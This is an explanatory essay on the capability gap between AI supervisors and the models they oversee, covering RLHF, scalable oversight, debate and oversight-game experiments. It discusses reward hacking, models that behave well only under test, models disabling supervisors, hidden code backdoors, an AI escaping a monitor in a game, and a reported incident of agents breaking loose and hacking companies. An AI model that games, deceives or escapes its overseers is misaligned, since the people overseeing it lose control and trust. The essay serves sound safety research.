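# Measuring the capability gap between AI supervisors and the models they supervise

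## What is the capability gap between a supervisor and a model?

Developers shape the behaviour of AI models by training them on judgments of their output. The *supervisor* is the person, AI model, or team that makes these judgments. The *capability gap* is how far a model's capability exceeds its supervisor's ability to judge its work. When a supervisor misses a fault, the training contains no signal to remove it. This method of correction has worked tolerably well so far, but it could stop working as the gap widens.

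Ordinary offices have the same problem on a small scale. Suppose a manager must approve a 900-line change to the company's billing software, which may or may not do what its author claims in the summary. The manager knows the business and can read code slowly, but could not have written the change.

### How judgments train a model

A language model first learns to predict huge amounts of text (pretraining), and then developers turn it into an assistant that follows instructions (post-training). Gains in capability increasingly come from post-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and most supervision happens there too.

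The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, people compare several possible answers to each request and mark the ones they prefer. A separate *reward model* learns to predict those preferences, and the assistant is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Burns and colleagues think this works very well as long as people can tell good behaviour from bad. They say it stops working when, for example, the assistant writes a million lines of complicated code, because no human reader could reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run.

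Human preferences are only one source of judgments. For work that no program can check automatically, *JudgmentBench* (2026) names two dominant forms of supervision: preferences between answers, and rubrics (written lists of grading criteria). AI models can do some of this judging. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model gives feedback according to written principles. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes this as a partial substitute for continuous human judgment.

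The outline of this recipe has stayed fairly stable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes pretraining, then post-training towards the values in a written constitution, with paid crowd workers who choose between answers and test the model for bad behaviour. Fable 5.2 came out two months later, and Mowshowitz's review of its system card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), found no meaningful difference in the training summary.

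### What iterative alignment needs

*Aligning* a model means getting it to apply its capability to the tasks and goals its developers choose. First attempts often fall short. *Iterative alignment* means repeatedly finding and correcting faults in each model, then applying the lessons to the next.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on the company's alignment blog, describes one version of the loop. Developers fine-tune a model and audit it with many methods in parallel. When an audit turns up a warning sign, they look for the cause, perhaps in the training data or the reward function, then rewind the training as far as needed and try again. They keep monitoring after release, and if they see a serious warning sign, they look for the cause again. In one small example from the essay, partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 showed signs of reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designers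 did not intend) on coding tasks, and Anthropic partially fixed this by adjusting its fine-tuning.

For such a loop to work, somebody has to see the fault, and there has to be time to correct it before it does lasting harm. John Wentworth's 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* describes failures of both conditions. In one example, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, so they make the software fail silently. The dashboard improves, but customers are no better off and the remaining faults are harder to find. Wentworth thinks RLHF has the same defect, since it rewards whatever looks good to the person judging. The essay's example of the timing problem is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. A test would have had to run for decades at large scale to reveal the harm, and in effect the petrol's widespread use was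 that test.

Anthropic's essay suggests that developers can meet both conditions for a while yet. Its hypothesis is that if an early human-level system were misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm, some known technique would probably reveal the misalignment in time. The essay also acknowledges that each pass through the loop slightly selects for models that the tests fail to catch.

### Doing and judging

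People discussing oversight often conflate what the model can do, what the supervisor can do, and what the supervisor can judge. The billing change shows why these need to be kept separate.

Suppose an AI coding agent wrote a code change for a manager. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines a model as capable of a task if modest extra training or a few good examples would get it to perform well, even if it performs badly when simply asked. By this definition, the agent's capability includes skill it did not use for the manager, so a sloppy change is poor evidence that the agent could not have written a better one.

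The agent's ability should be compared with the manager's *judging ability*, meaning how reliably a supervisor can tell good work from bad, rather than with the manager's own coding skill, because the manager is not competing with the agent. The manager can run the new software on last month's invoices and compare the totals, or ask why the agent altered a function that had nothing to do with the request. Neither check takes the skill to write 900 lines of billing code, and many people in the field hold that judging is generally easier than doing.

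Judging work is not always easier than doing it, though. Wentworth points out that people who know little about software engineering cannot tell good engineers from bad ones. A manager may also need to know more about code than whether it works. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a defense of OpenAI's approach, Jan Leike describes a case where judging may be harder than doing. If the manager suspects that the code hides something harmful, and so dares not run it before reviewing it, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the hidden flaw. How well the manager can judge the work therefore depends on the task and on which checks the manager can safely use.

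To measure judging ability, an experimenter needs *ground truth*, which means answers known to be correct, to score the judgments against. A colleague could take 100 correct code changes, plant a bug in 50 of them, and count how often the manager makes the right call. A manager who scored 90 would be a good judge, while a score of 50 would be no better than chance. Leike describes a similar procedure for model answers, in which researchers deliberately make some answers better or worse and then measure how well people can tell. But the situation the experiment stands for has no ground truth. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they score their models against correct labels that nobody would have for a superhuman model doing tasks that humans cannot evaluate.

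The capability gap compares the model's capability with the supervisor's ability to judge its work. If both are scores on a points scale, the gap is the difference between them. On a scale such as task length, a ratio makes more sense. Suppose the agent can complete changes that would take a skilled programmer eight hours, and the manager can reliably judge changes that would take up to two. The gap is a factor of four. If a year later the agent can complete sixteen-hour changes and the manager, with better tools, can judge four-hour ones, the gap is still a factor of four, even though the agent's capability has doubled.

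The two numbers are hard to compare because one measures how well the model does tasks and the other measures how well the supervisor judges them. Completing half of a set of eight-hour tasks is hard for an agent, but a supervisor could get half of all approve-or-reject decisions right by guessing. Putting both abilities on one scale requires deciding which level of judging corresponds to which level of doing, and the size of the gap depends partly on that decision.

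### When the supervisor is partly an AI

The manager increasingly has help from AI tools. Osmani (2026) explains in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep pace with writing because experienced engineers could review code faster than their juniors produced it. Coding agents now produce code faster than engineers can review it, and Osmani uses AI tools to sort the queue of incoming changes. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. These figures deserve some caution because a company that sells AI code review sponsored the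 survey.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes two problems for human supervision, which arise when an agent acts faster than a person can review its work and when it operates outside the reviewer's expertise. The second is a capability gap. A manager who has a free week to review one change and still cannot tell whether it is sound faces this gap, whereas a manager with 200 easy changes waiting needs more time or more colleagues. In practice the two problems overlap, because people judge worse when they are in a hurry.

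AI help can address both. Leike cites an experiment in which AI-written critiques led people to find 50% more flaws than they found unaided, even though the model was far from superhuman. Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with an unreliable assistant answered hard questions better than either the people or the assistant could alone. Judging ability is therefore a property of the person, tools, time and AI assistance combined, and it can grow when the assistants improve from one generation to the next.

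Giving a supervisor AI help does not automatically make it more capable. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of humans and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. In code review, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) surveyed developers at a large software company, received 2,590 responses, and found no correlation between using AI review and less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes. This is weak evidence against AI review, because the teams with the worst backlogs may be the most likely to adopt it, but it does count against assuming that adding an AI reviewer solves the problem.

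A supervisor can also change what they judge. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes, as an opinion, that a reviewer who cannot assess every change should instead assess the decisions and contracts (statements of what a piece of code must do) behind the changes. The manager would approve one page on how invoices round and who may issue refunds, and an automatic process would check the 900 lines against that page. This would make the manager's task far easier, but the manager would have to trust the automatic check and hope that the page left out nothing important.

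### Scalable oversight and takeoff speed

*Scalable oversight* is the usual name for methods meant to let supervisors judge models that outperform them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues about using a limited amount of human oversight effectively, a problem closer to a shortage of supervisors' time than to a capability gap. Bowman and colleagues later shifted the emphasis to systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires, where the capability gap is the whole difficulty.

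The proposals include debate, in which AI models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, and giving the weaker supervisor more computing power. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists both and warns that they might not scale to superhuman systems. It describes the aim as letting less capable *systems* oversee more capable ones, where the supervisors can include combinations of humans and trusted weaker models. Most of this is still research, and according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, no leading lab had been documented using such protocols in production as of October 2026.

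How long developers have to improve these methods depends on *takeoff speed*, which is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. In a slow takeoff, the manager supervises a series of agents, each somewhat better than the last, and can improve the review process between them. A fast takeoff removes most of those chances to improve. In the extreme case Wentworth describes, capabilities jump suddenly, and the design of the system that makes the jump has to be right on the first try.

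In its essay, Anthropic limits its plan to early human-level systems for a related reason. It expects the plan's key assumptions to start failing once models are substantially superhuman at reasoning, and hopes that by then automated researchers of roughly human ability will be helping with the problem. Some people inside the labs think there is already little room for error. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer, as reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

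The question is whether the success of iterative alignment depends more on the capability gap than on models' absolute capability, and whether anyone could track that gap from one generation of models to the next. Three methods might measure it. Oversight games set a model against its supervisor and rate both from the results. Performance gap recovered measures how much of a strong model's ability comes through when a weaker supervisor trains it. In sandwiching experiments, non-experts supervise a model more capable than they are, and researchers score the result using expert judgments or known answers.

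## Why might the gap matter more than how capable the model is?

Suppose a manager who reviews an AI agent's billing code catches nearly every fault this year, then misses many next year after switching to a better agent. The agent may have moved too far ahead of what the manager can check, or it may have become capable of something that no reviewer would have caught. If the manager's judging ability has stayed the same, these explanations are very hard to tell apart, because the gap and the agent's capability have grown by the same factor. We can distinguish them only when the supervisor improves too. A manager with much better tools could safely review a much better agent if the gap is what matters, but the tools would make little difference if absolute capability is what matters.

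Past experience does not settle whether the gap or absolute capability matters more, either. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), an Anthropic researcher called most large language models of the time "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about later ones. This is consistent with both views, because the models of the time were less capable in absolute terms and also closer to what people could judge.

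### Why a fixed supervisor loses

A frozen reward model that scores an assistant's answers is a simple example of why the gap might matter more. The reward model has blind spots, which are answers that it scores highly but that people would reject if they understood them. A weak assistant rarely finds these answers, but a more capable one finds more of them, and training reinforces their use because they score well. Above some level of capability, the assistant scores higher by exploiting the blind spots than by doing the task properly.

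Developers can retrain the reward model on the tricks they catch the assistant using, but this works only as long as they keep up with the assistant. If the assistant consistently improves faster than its supervisor, it will eventually game the supervisor, and the supervisor's slower improvement only delays this. Unaided people are in roughly this position because they can't double their skill at reading code every few months. So supervision has to improve at least as fast as the model, and people will need automated help to manage that.

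A proposed training scheme called an *oversight league* applies this conclusion directly by trying to keep an evaluator slightly ahead of the model at all times. The model and evaluator train against each other, and each learns from the other's current and past strategies. The evaluator also gets training that the model does not. For example, an optimiser constructs the input that the evaluator would rate most highly, which is likely to be absurd, and the evaluator learns to reject it.

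Among other things, the scheme assumes that every supervisor will work from an approximation of human values, because nobody will write them down exactly before very powerful AI arrives. This seems safe to assume. The scheme also assumes that a single scale can rank the model and the evaluator, which is harder to accept. An evaluator might be excellent at spotting arithmetic errors but poor at spotting security holes, so whether the model is ahead could depend on the task.

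Another assumption is that the evaluator and the model can learn from each other while the evaluator keeps a small lead. The evidence comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake images and another tries to detect them. These networks work, but they are notoriously hard to train. The most drastic assumption is that even a small lead for the model would be catastrophic because the model would use it to make the lead permanent. The argument that the gap matters does not depend on this assumption. If it is false, developers who fall behind can return to an earlier version of the model and improve their checks before trying again.

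The claim that a capable enough model can game any fixed supervisor has an exception. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike imagines an AI that proves mathematical statements and a proof checker that judges its proofs. The checker is a fixed program, and barring bugs it accepts only valid proofs, however capable the AI is. A model can game a fixed supervisor that only approximates what people want, but not one that tests for exactly that. Most of what people want from AI has no such test, and even in mathematics someone has to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

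### A supervisor who improves with the model

Paul Christiano, who led alignment at OpenAI and helped invent RLHF, proposed a way for supervisors to keep up with the models they supervise. A person splits a hard question into parts, gives each part to a copy of the current model, and combines the results. This team should be more capable than any single copy. Developers then train a new model to do alone what the team would have done. The person gets copies of the new model as assistants, and the process repeats. In every round, the team should stay ahead of the model in training, even after that model has overtaken the person working alone.

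Christiano has also described a version in which the model and the supervisor's assistant share one neural network. The model proposes plans, and people evaluate a random sample of its decisions with help from the assistant, which sees all the data the model sees. If the model consults a calculator, for example, the assistant sees the answer too. So anything that helps the model make better plans should also help the assistant judge them. To argue that the gap would widen, someone would have to identify something the model gained and the assistant didn't.

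One possible explanation is that shared data does not guarantee shared knowledge. The model may rely on some fact about the world that the assistant never uses when answering questions, and Christiano's research focused on this case. Leike reports that researchers tried to measure something similar. They trained a model to classify answers as flawed or sound, then compared the flaws it could recognise with those it mentioned when asked for a critique. The difference was surprisingly small, which is encouraging, but it did not shrink in larger models.

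*Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2025) treats the gap as something developers can set. It proposes training increasingly capable models on increasingly hard tasks. At each step, developers would train a model on known answers or on answers from the previous round, look for harmful behaviour in a controlled setting, and correct it with the help of people and earlier models. They would then measure the result and choose the size of the next step. If the step is too big, the new model copies its weaker teacher's mistakes. If it is too small, the new model may barely have the skill developers hope to bring out. The proposal is conceptual, so the right step size remains an open question.

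Kim and colleagues ran a small experiment on how much the supervisor's ability matters. One AI model argued for the correct answer to a question, a second argued for a wrong answer, and a third judged between them. With GPT-4-Turbo in all three roles, the judge was right 62% of the time. Using the stronger GPT-4o to argue for the correct answer raised this to 67%, and then using GPT-4o as the judge as well raised it to 74%. Kim and colleagues conclude that a stronger judge matters more than a stronger debater.

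Their other results make this less clear. When GPT-4o argued for the wrong answer against an honest GPT-4-Turbo, using the stronger model as judge didn't help. The GPT-4o judge was right 57% of the time, and the GPT-4-Turbo judge 60%. Accuracy also rose from 62% with GPT-4-Turbo in all three roles to 69% with GPT-4o in all three. The judge and debaters were equally capable in both setups, so accuracy should not have changed if only the gap mattered. But the questions were the same, so the stronger judge probably depended less on the debaters.

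### Is judging easier than doing?

Christiano's scheme needs the supervisor to start each round ahead of the model. If the assistants are no smarter than the model in training, that lead has to come from somewhere else. Leike thinks it comes from evaluation being generally easier than generation, which gives a person with AI help an advantage over a similarly capable AI that does the work. His preferred method, recursive reward modelling, uses this advantage repeatedly, with AI assistants helping people judge work they could not judge alone. Leike does not expect the method to scale forever. It only has to scale far enough for people to supervise AI that does alignment research, which could then help with whatever comes next.

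Some of Leike's evidence comes from formal problems. Most computer scientists believe there is a large class of problems whose solutions are quick to check but slow to find. Leike also gives everyday examples, such as football spectators who can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and buyers who can compare smartphones they could never build.

Leike's most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviewers who spend three hours each take 12. Separate committees nevertheless agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, which Leike calls incredibly high given the difference in effort. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on about 63% of them, and committees that agree can both be wrong. The 77% agreement shows that quick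 judgments contain real information, but not that reviewers reliably recognise good research.

Leike also lists exceptions to the claim that judging work is easier than doing it. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a squiggle is genuine. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot check the contents without laboratory equipment, and low-quality products often flood that market. The most important exception for AI is work designed to pass inspection. Someone can plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the random numbers in its training, and a reviewer who does not know this would approve the malicious training code. How much easier judging is than doing therefore depends partly on whether the model is trying to mislead its supervisor.

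A cautious supervisor can refuse work that the model cannot justify. Suppose an agent writes code that is correct only if a certain large number is prime. The agent can reliably guess that the number is prime but can offer no evidence. Leike would throw the code away, whether or not the guess was right. Under this policy, as the gap widens, supervisors lose more and more good work before they are in danger. A company under pressure to ship products might not tolerate the waste. Leike thinks this waste matters less for automated alignment research, which does not compete directly with other systems in a market.

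### Dangers that start at a fixed level

Critics of the gap view can object that some dangers begin when a model reaches a certain level of capability, however good its supervisor is. Irreversible harm is the clearest case. A supervisor who misses one fault in a thousand may be good enough for an agent whose worst mistake is a wrong invoice, but not for one whose worst mistake is permanent. The gap affects how often the supervisor misses something, and absolute capability affects how much harm each miss can do. So even if the gap stays constant, supervisors have to miss fewer faults as models become more capable to keep the risk the same.

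Another threshold is the ability to recognise tests. A model that can tell a test from real use can behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. The supervisor might judge all the behaviour it sees correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about the model, because that behaviour is unrepresentative.

Christiano, whose scheme is central to the case for the gap, has described such a threshold for strategic behaviour. Early models try to cheat for reward, and their supervisor catches and corrects them, so they learn to behave. A later model is capable enough to disable the supervisor, and does so without any failed attempts first. The supervisor's record looks excellent until then. Kim and colleagues also warn that the risk could arrive suddenly, once a system is powerful enough to pursue its own goals.

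Some strategic behaviour has already appeared outside deliberate tests. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) recounts that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. It describes swarms of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. This is good evidence that models can now act strategically, but weaker evidence that better supervision would have been useless. People didn't need superhuman judgment to see that hacking another company is wrong, but they did need to notice it in time.

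Defenders of the gap view can reply that concealment also depends on the gap. A model that plans to disable its supervisor must first hide the plan, and whether it can do so depends on how well the supervisor can detect such plans. I think this reply works better for hiding the plan than for the final step of disabling the supervisor.

Once a model can defeat the security around it, the relevant comparison is between the model and that security, because a supervisor who sees exactly what is happening may still be unable to stop it.

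Some work may also be beyond human judgment at any ratio. Conitzer, in *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, compares judging such work to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can give useful feedback on whether to have dinner or go to the park first. But it has never been abroad, and even after the move it would barely understand what had happened, let alone what the alternative was. Even with more time or better tools, the dog could not judge countries almost as well as a person. If some AI decisions are like this for people, it is meaningless to describe the gap on those decisions as "twice as wide".

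People are in the dog's position unless someone can break a hard judgment into easy ones, which nobody has found a way to do for the dog. Christiano has played a game, inspired by the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, in which two debaters disagree about what a picture shows. One says it shows a cat because it has pointed ears. When the other challenges this, the first makes a simpler claim, that two lines meet at a certain angle. The claims keep getting simpler until they concern a single pixel, which is the only part of the picture the judge may look at. Christiano believes the honest debater can win quite easily under these rules, which would let the judge reach a sound verdict without seeing the whole picture.

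### Where Yudkowsky and Irving disagree

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment, debated Irving for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), they began by taking turns stating beliefs, while the listener held up a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky said that current human institutions, or anything close to them, probably could not achieve superalignment, the alignment of AI far more capable than people. Irving signalled strong disagreement. They later discussed scalable oversight in depth.

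In Yudkowsky's wider case, the danger comes from AI reaching a certain level of capability. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like current methods. It also argues that AI tends to pass through the human range quickly. In Go, AI went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest within a year. That speed would also worry someone who thinks the gap matters more, because human supervisors would have little time in which they are about as capable as the model.

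Irving responds to such pessimism with a research programme. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025), Irving and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that debate could help solve *outer alignment*, the problem of training a model towards the right objective. This would also require good human input, guarantees that training explores enough possible behaviour, and a solution to the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater makes a case that contains an error but is so long and tangled that the honest debater cannot find it. The pixel game works because each challenge leads to a simpler claim, which does not happen when a debater challenges an obfuscated argument.

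A pessimist can reply that one of these conditions is an unsolved problem, and that outer alignment does not guarantee that the model adopts the objective. In online comments, Irving has conceded that later experiments on scalable oversight were too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments, and said that the institute hoped for more trials with human participants and for datasets that probe the problem. Good results from those experiments are therefore only weakly reassuring. But they do not support Yudkowsky's claim either, because experiments that could not have detected the problem provide little evidence about how common it is.

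Christiano's recent position is somewhere between the two. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow. According to Patel's summary, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few model generations, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. On this view, closing the gap is worth doing but may not be enough.

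### What the gap view implies for takeoff speed

A common argument for slowing AI development is that it gives people more time to make each model safe. If the gap is what matters, the benefit depends on what happens to judging ability in the meantime. Suppose capability doubles every *a* months and judging ability doubles every *b* months. After *t* months, the ratio between them has grown by a factor of

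2^(*t*(1/*a* − 1/*b*)).

If *b* equals *a*, the exponent is zero and the ratio stays constant no matter how fast both grow. If *b* is larger than *a*, judging falls behind.

We can at least borrow an existing measurement for *a*. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. It measures how well models do tasks, not how well they judge work, so *b* has to be a guess.

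With *a* = 3.6, capability grows about 10-fold in 12 months. If judging ability doubles half as often (*b* = 7.2), it grows about 3.2-fold, and so does the ratio. If both slow to half speed (*a* = 7.2 and *b* = 14.4), the ratio grows only 1.8-fold in a year. But capability then takes 24 months to grow 10-fold, and the ratio again grows 3.2-fold in that time, so developers reach the same model with the same gap a year later.

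This follows from the formula, because the ratio grows by *G*^(1 − *a*/*b*) in the time capability grows by a factor *G*. Slowing both equally leaves *a*/*b* unchanged, while slowing capability alone raises it. If *a* rises to 7.2 while *b* stays at 7.2, the ratio stops growing.

The next table compares several kinds of supervisor. The ratio starts at 1 in the first three rows. In the last row, the supervisor is an AI model that is always four months behind the model it supervises and judges tasks of the same length as those it can do itself.

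| Supervisor | Ratio after 12 months, *a* = 3.6 | Ratio after 12 months, *a* = 7.2 | Ratio after 24 months, *a* = 7.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging ability stays fixed | 10 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Judging ability doubles half as often as capability | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Judging ability doubles every 7.2 months | 3.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Supervising model four months behind | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With a fixed human supervisor, a slowdown only delays the growth of the ratio, which still reaches 10 when capability has grown 10-fold. The lagging model does much better because its ratio is the capability growth over four months, 2^(4/*a*), which does not increase from year to year. Slowing down reduces that ratio from about 2.2 to about 1.5. This is why nested scalable oversight, in which each checked model supervises the next, is attractive, although the person at the start of the chain still has to trust every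 link.

Whether slower progress narrows the gap depends on why the supervisor lags. If developers need four months to test a model before they trust it as a supervisor, and still need four months when progress slows, the gap shrinks. If the supervisor is simply the previous generation, and generations arrive half as often, the lag doubles to eight months and the ratio returns to 2.2. A sudden jump is worse than either case. If a new model is 10 times as capable as the previous one, and the previous one supervises it, the ratio is 10 from the first day, regardless of the average growth rate.

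The same arithmetic applies to Leike's principle that judging is easier than doing. Suppose a supervisor can always judge tasks 10 times as long as those they can do. For a human supervisor whose ability stays fixed, this advantage lasts 12 months at *a* = 3.6 and 24 months at *a* = 7.2. It delays the point at which the model outgrows the supervisor, but the gap grows just as fast. The advantage would help much more if it increased with the difficulty of the task, as it seems to for formal problems that are quick to check and slow to solve. Leike's other examples do not show whether it increases for reviewing code or research.

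The case for a slowdown depends heavily on where judging ability comes from. If it comes from people who learn from experience, build better tools, and run long trials, much of that work takes calendar time, and slowing capability would let judging ability catch up. If it comes mostly from AI assistants, slowing the models slows the assistants too. A commenter on Leike's essay worried that alignment work would always lag behind capabilities, until systems were too powerful to control. The essay partly answers this. Once AI does much of the research, developers can move computing power from capabilities to alignment whenever their methods fall short, which would raise *a* and lower *b* together. They would have to know that the gap was growing and choose to make this shift.

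The growth rates are uncertain. METR (2026) found a doubling time of about seven months in data from 2019 to 2025, so the "slow" case above is close to the older trend. METR also warned that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval was 2.3 times the best estimate, which is more than the 2.2-fold gap between a model and a supervisor four months behind it.

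## How does the chance of successful oversight change as the gap widens?

Growth rates show how fast the capability gap widens, but not how much the widening harms oversight. A supervisor might still catch most faults in the work of a far more capable model, or almost none. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by having AI models play games against one another. One model plays the supervisor, and the other plays an opponent, usually more capable, that tries to deceive the supervisor or escape its control.

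### Two ratings for every model

The researchers paired up to 14 models with one another in both roles and recorded how often the supervisor won. They then converted the win rates into Elo ratings, the system chess players use to compare their strength. If the supervisor's rating is *S* and the opponent's is *O*, the supervisor's chance of winning is

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*O* − *S*)/400)).

A supervisor with the same rating as the model wins half the time. One who trails by 200 points wins 24% of the time, and one who trails by 400 wins 9.1% of the time. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds against the supervisor by 10.

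Unlike a chess player, each model here has two ratings in every game, one as supervisor and one as opponent, because a model that is good at catching deception may be poor at deceiving. These separate ratings partly answer the objection that no single scale can rank a model and its evaluator, since we can compare any supervisor's rating with any opponent's within a game. We cannot compare ratings from different games, because adding 100 points to every rating in one game would not change its predicted win rates.

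As a separate measure of each model's general capability, the researchers used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. This *general Elo* ranged from 1103 for a small Llama model to 1377 for the GPT-4o model behind ChatGPT in early 2025. The general gap in a contest is the opponent's general Elo minus the supervisor's.

### How general ability turns into skill at a game

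Engels and colleagues expected a plot of game rating against general Elo to have three phases. At first, a model is too weak to play the game competently, and small gains in general ability don't change its rating. In the second phase, its rating rises with general ability, which they model as a straight line. Finally, the game saturates because play can't get any better. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one is much more capable at everything else.

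In symbols, a model with general Elo *g* has a game rating of

- *E*₁ if *g* is at or below *g*₁,
- *E*₁ + *α*(*g* − *g*₁) if *g* is between *g*₁ and *g*₂,
- *E*₂ if *g* is at or above *g*₂.

The slope *α* is the number of game points a model gains for each point of general Elo.

They first tried this on a simple game in which two players take turns counting up from 1. Each player says between one and four numbers per turn, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by saying "1" and then ending their next turns on 6, 11 and 16. The models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings showed all three phases, with the upper plateau beginning once models found the winning strategy. Some of the weaker models did not fit the curve.

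Performance saturates when both sides play as well as the game allows. Beyond that point, making the opponent more capable doesn't help it win, so a wider capability gap no longer changes the odds of successful oversight. Leike's proof checker is an extreme case.

### The same gap gives different odds

The four oversight games differ in what the supervisor has to do.

- **Mafia.** Five villagers, who are the supervisors, discuss who among them is secretly a killer and vote players out.
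- **Debate.** Two debaters argue for opposite answers to a question, and the supervisor decides which is right.
- **Backdoor Code.** The opponent hides a flaw in a working program, and the supervisor has to say whether there is one.
- **Wargames.** An AI at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitoring AI tries to stop it. A third model narrates the events and decides who won.

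In Mafia, more capable models did better in both roles, but their ratings rose faster as supervisors. In Debate, supervisors improved with general ability and opponents did not, partly because the rules count both debaters as the opponent, so a more persuasive model argues better for the right answer as well as the wrong one. The main result used questions that invite common misconceptions. Results were similar on two other question sets, but on a fourth neither role improved much. Each set had only 20 questions.

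In Wargames, as in Debate, supervisors performed better as their capability increased, while opponents' performance stayed roughly flat. The opponents' result is hard to interpret because the outcomes depended so heavily on the narrator, which put the same named scientist in 12% of the stories. More capable opponents also used much the same strategies as weaker ones. Their performance may have stayed flat because the story gave them little chance to use their extra ability.

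In Backdoor Code, by contrast, the opponents' ratings rose steeply with general ability, while the supervisors' ratings barely changed. Supervisors started well ahead, and even the strongest opponents won little more than half their games against the weakest supervisors. But if both trends continued, opponents would eventually overtake supervisors.

The steep slope mostly reflects the opponents' coding ability, which makes it less alarming. To win, an opponent had to write a flaw that let the program pass its ordinary tests but made it fail on a particular input. Many attempts failed before any supervisor looked at the code. More capable opponents produced working flaws more often, but Engels and colleagues found that supervisors were no worse at spotting the working flaws of capable models than those of weak ones. Once a model can write a working flaw every time, it could improve further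 only by concealing its flaws better.

The slopes bear directly on whether the gap matters more than absolute capability. Suppose a supervisor's game rating rises by *s* points for each point of general Elo, and an opponent's by *o* points. If the supervisor has general Elo *g* and the opponent is Δ points higher, the opponent's lead in the game is

*c* + *o*Δ + (*o* − *s*)*g*,

where *c* is a constant for that game. When the slopes are equal, the last term disappears and the odds depend only on the gap. When they differ, the odds also depend on how capable both models are.

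For example, suppose a supervisor wins half the time against an opponent 200 points more capable, and both models then improve by 200 points, leaving the general gap unchanged. If *s* is 1 and *o* is 0.5, the supervisor gains 100 game points on the opponent and wins 64% of the time. If the slopes are swapped, it wins only 36%. So as both models improve, a constant gap would become safer in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, and more dangerous in Backdoor Code, as long as the lines stay straight.

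### Splitting the gap into steps

A supervisor that would lose to a much more capable model might still beat a slightly more capable one. Nested scalable oversight tries to exploit this. The first supervisor checks a slightly more capable model, which then supervises a more capable one, and so on up to the target. Burns and colleagues tried a related idea in training, using intermediate models on chess puzzles. Nested oversight works only if every step succeeds, so its overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

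For example, let both slopes be 1, and let the first supervisor have a general Elo of 1000 and the target 1400. Suppose first that a supervisor and its opponent are evenly matched in the game when their general Elo is equal. With one step, the supervisor trails by 400 points and wins 9.1% of the time. With two steps, the 1000-point model supervises a 1200-point model, which then supervises the target. Each supervisor trails by only 200 points and wins 24.0% of the time, but both have to win, so oversight succeeds 5.8% of the time (0.240 × 0.240), less often than with one step.

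Now suppose judging gives a supervisor a 400-point lead in the game against an opponent of equal general ability. In a single step, the target's extra 400 points cancel this lead, and the supervisor wins 50% of the time. With two steps, each supervisor leads by 200 points and wins 76.0% of the time, so the chain succeeds 57.7% of the time. With three steps, each supervisor leads by 267 points and wins 82.3% of the time, so the chain succeeds 55.7% of the time.

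| Number of steps | Supervisor and opponent level at equal ability | Supervisor 400 points ahead at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% |
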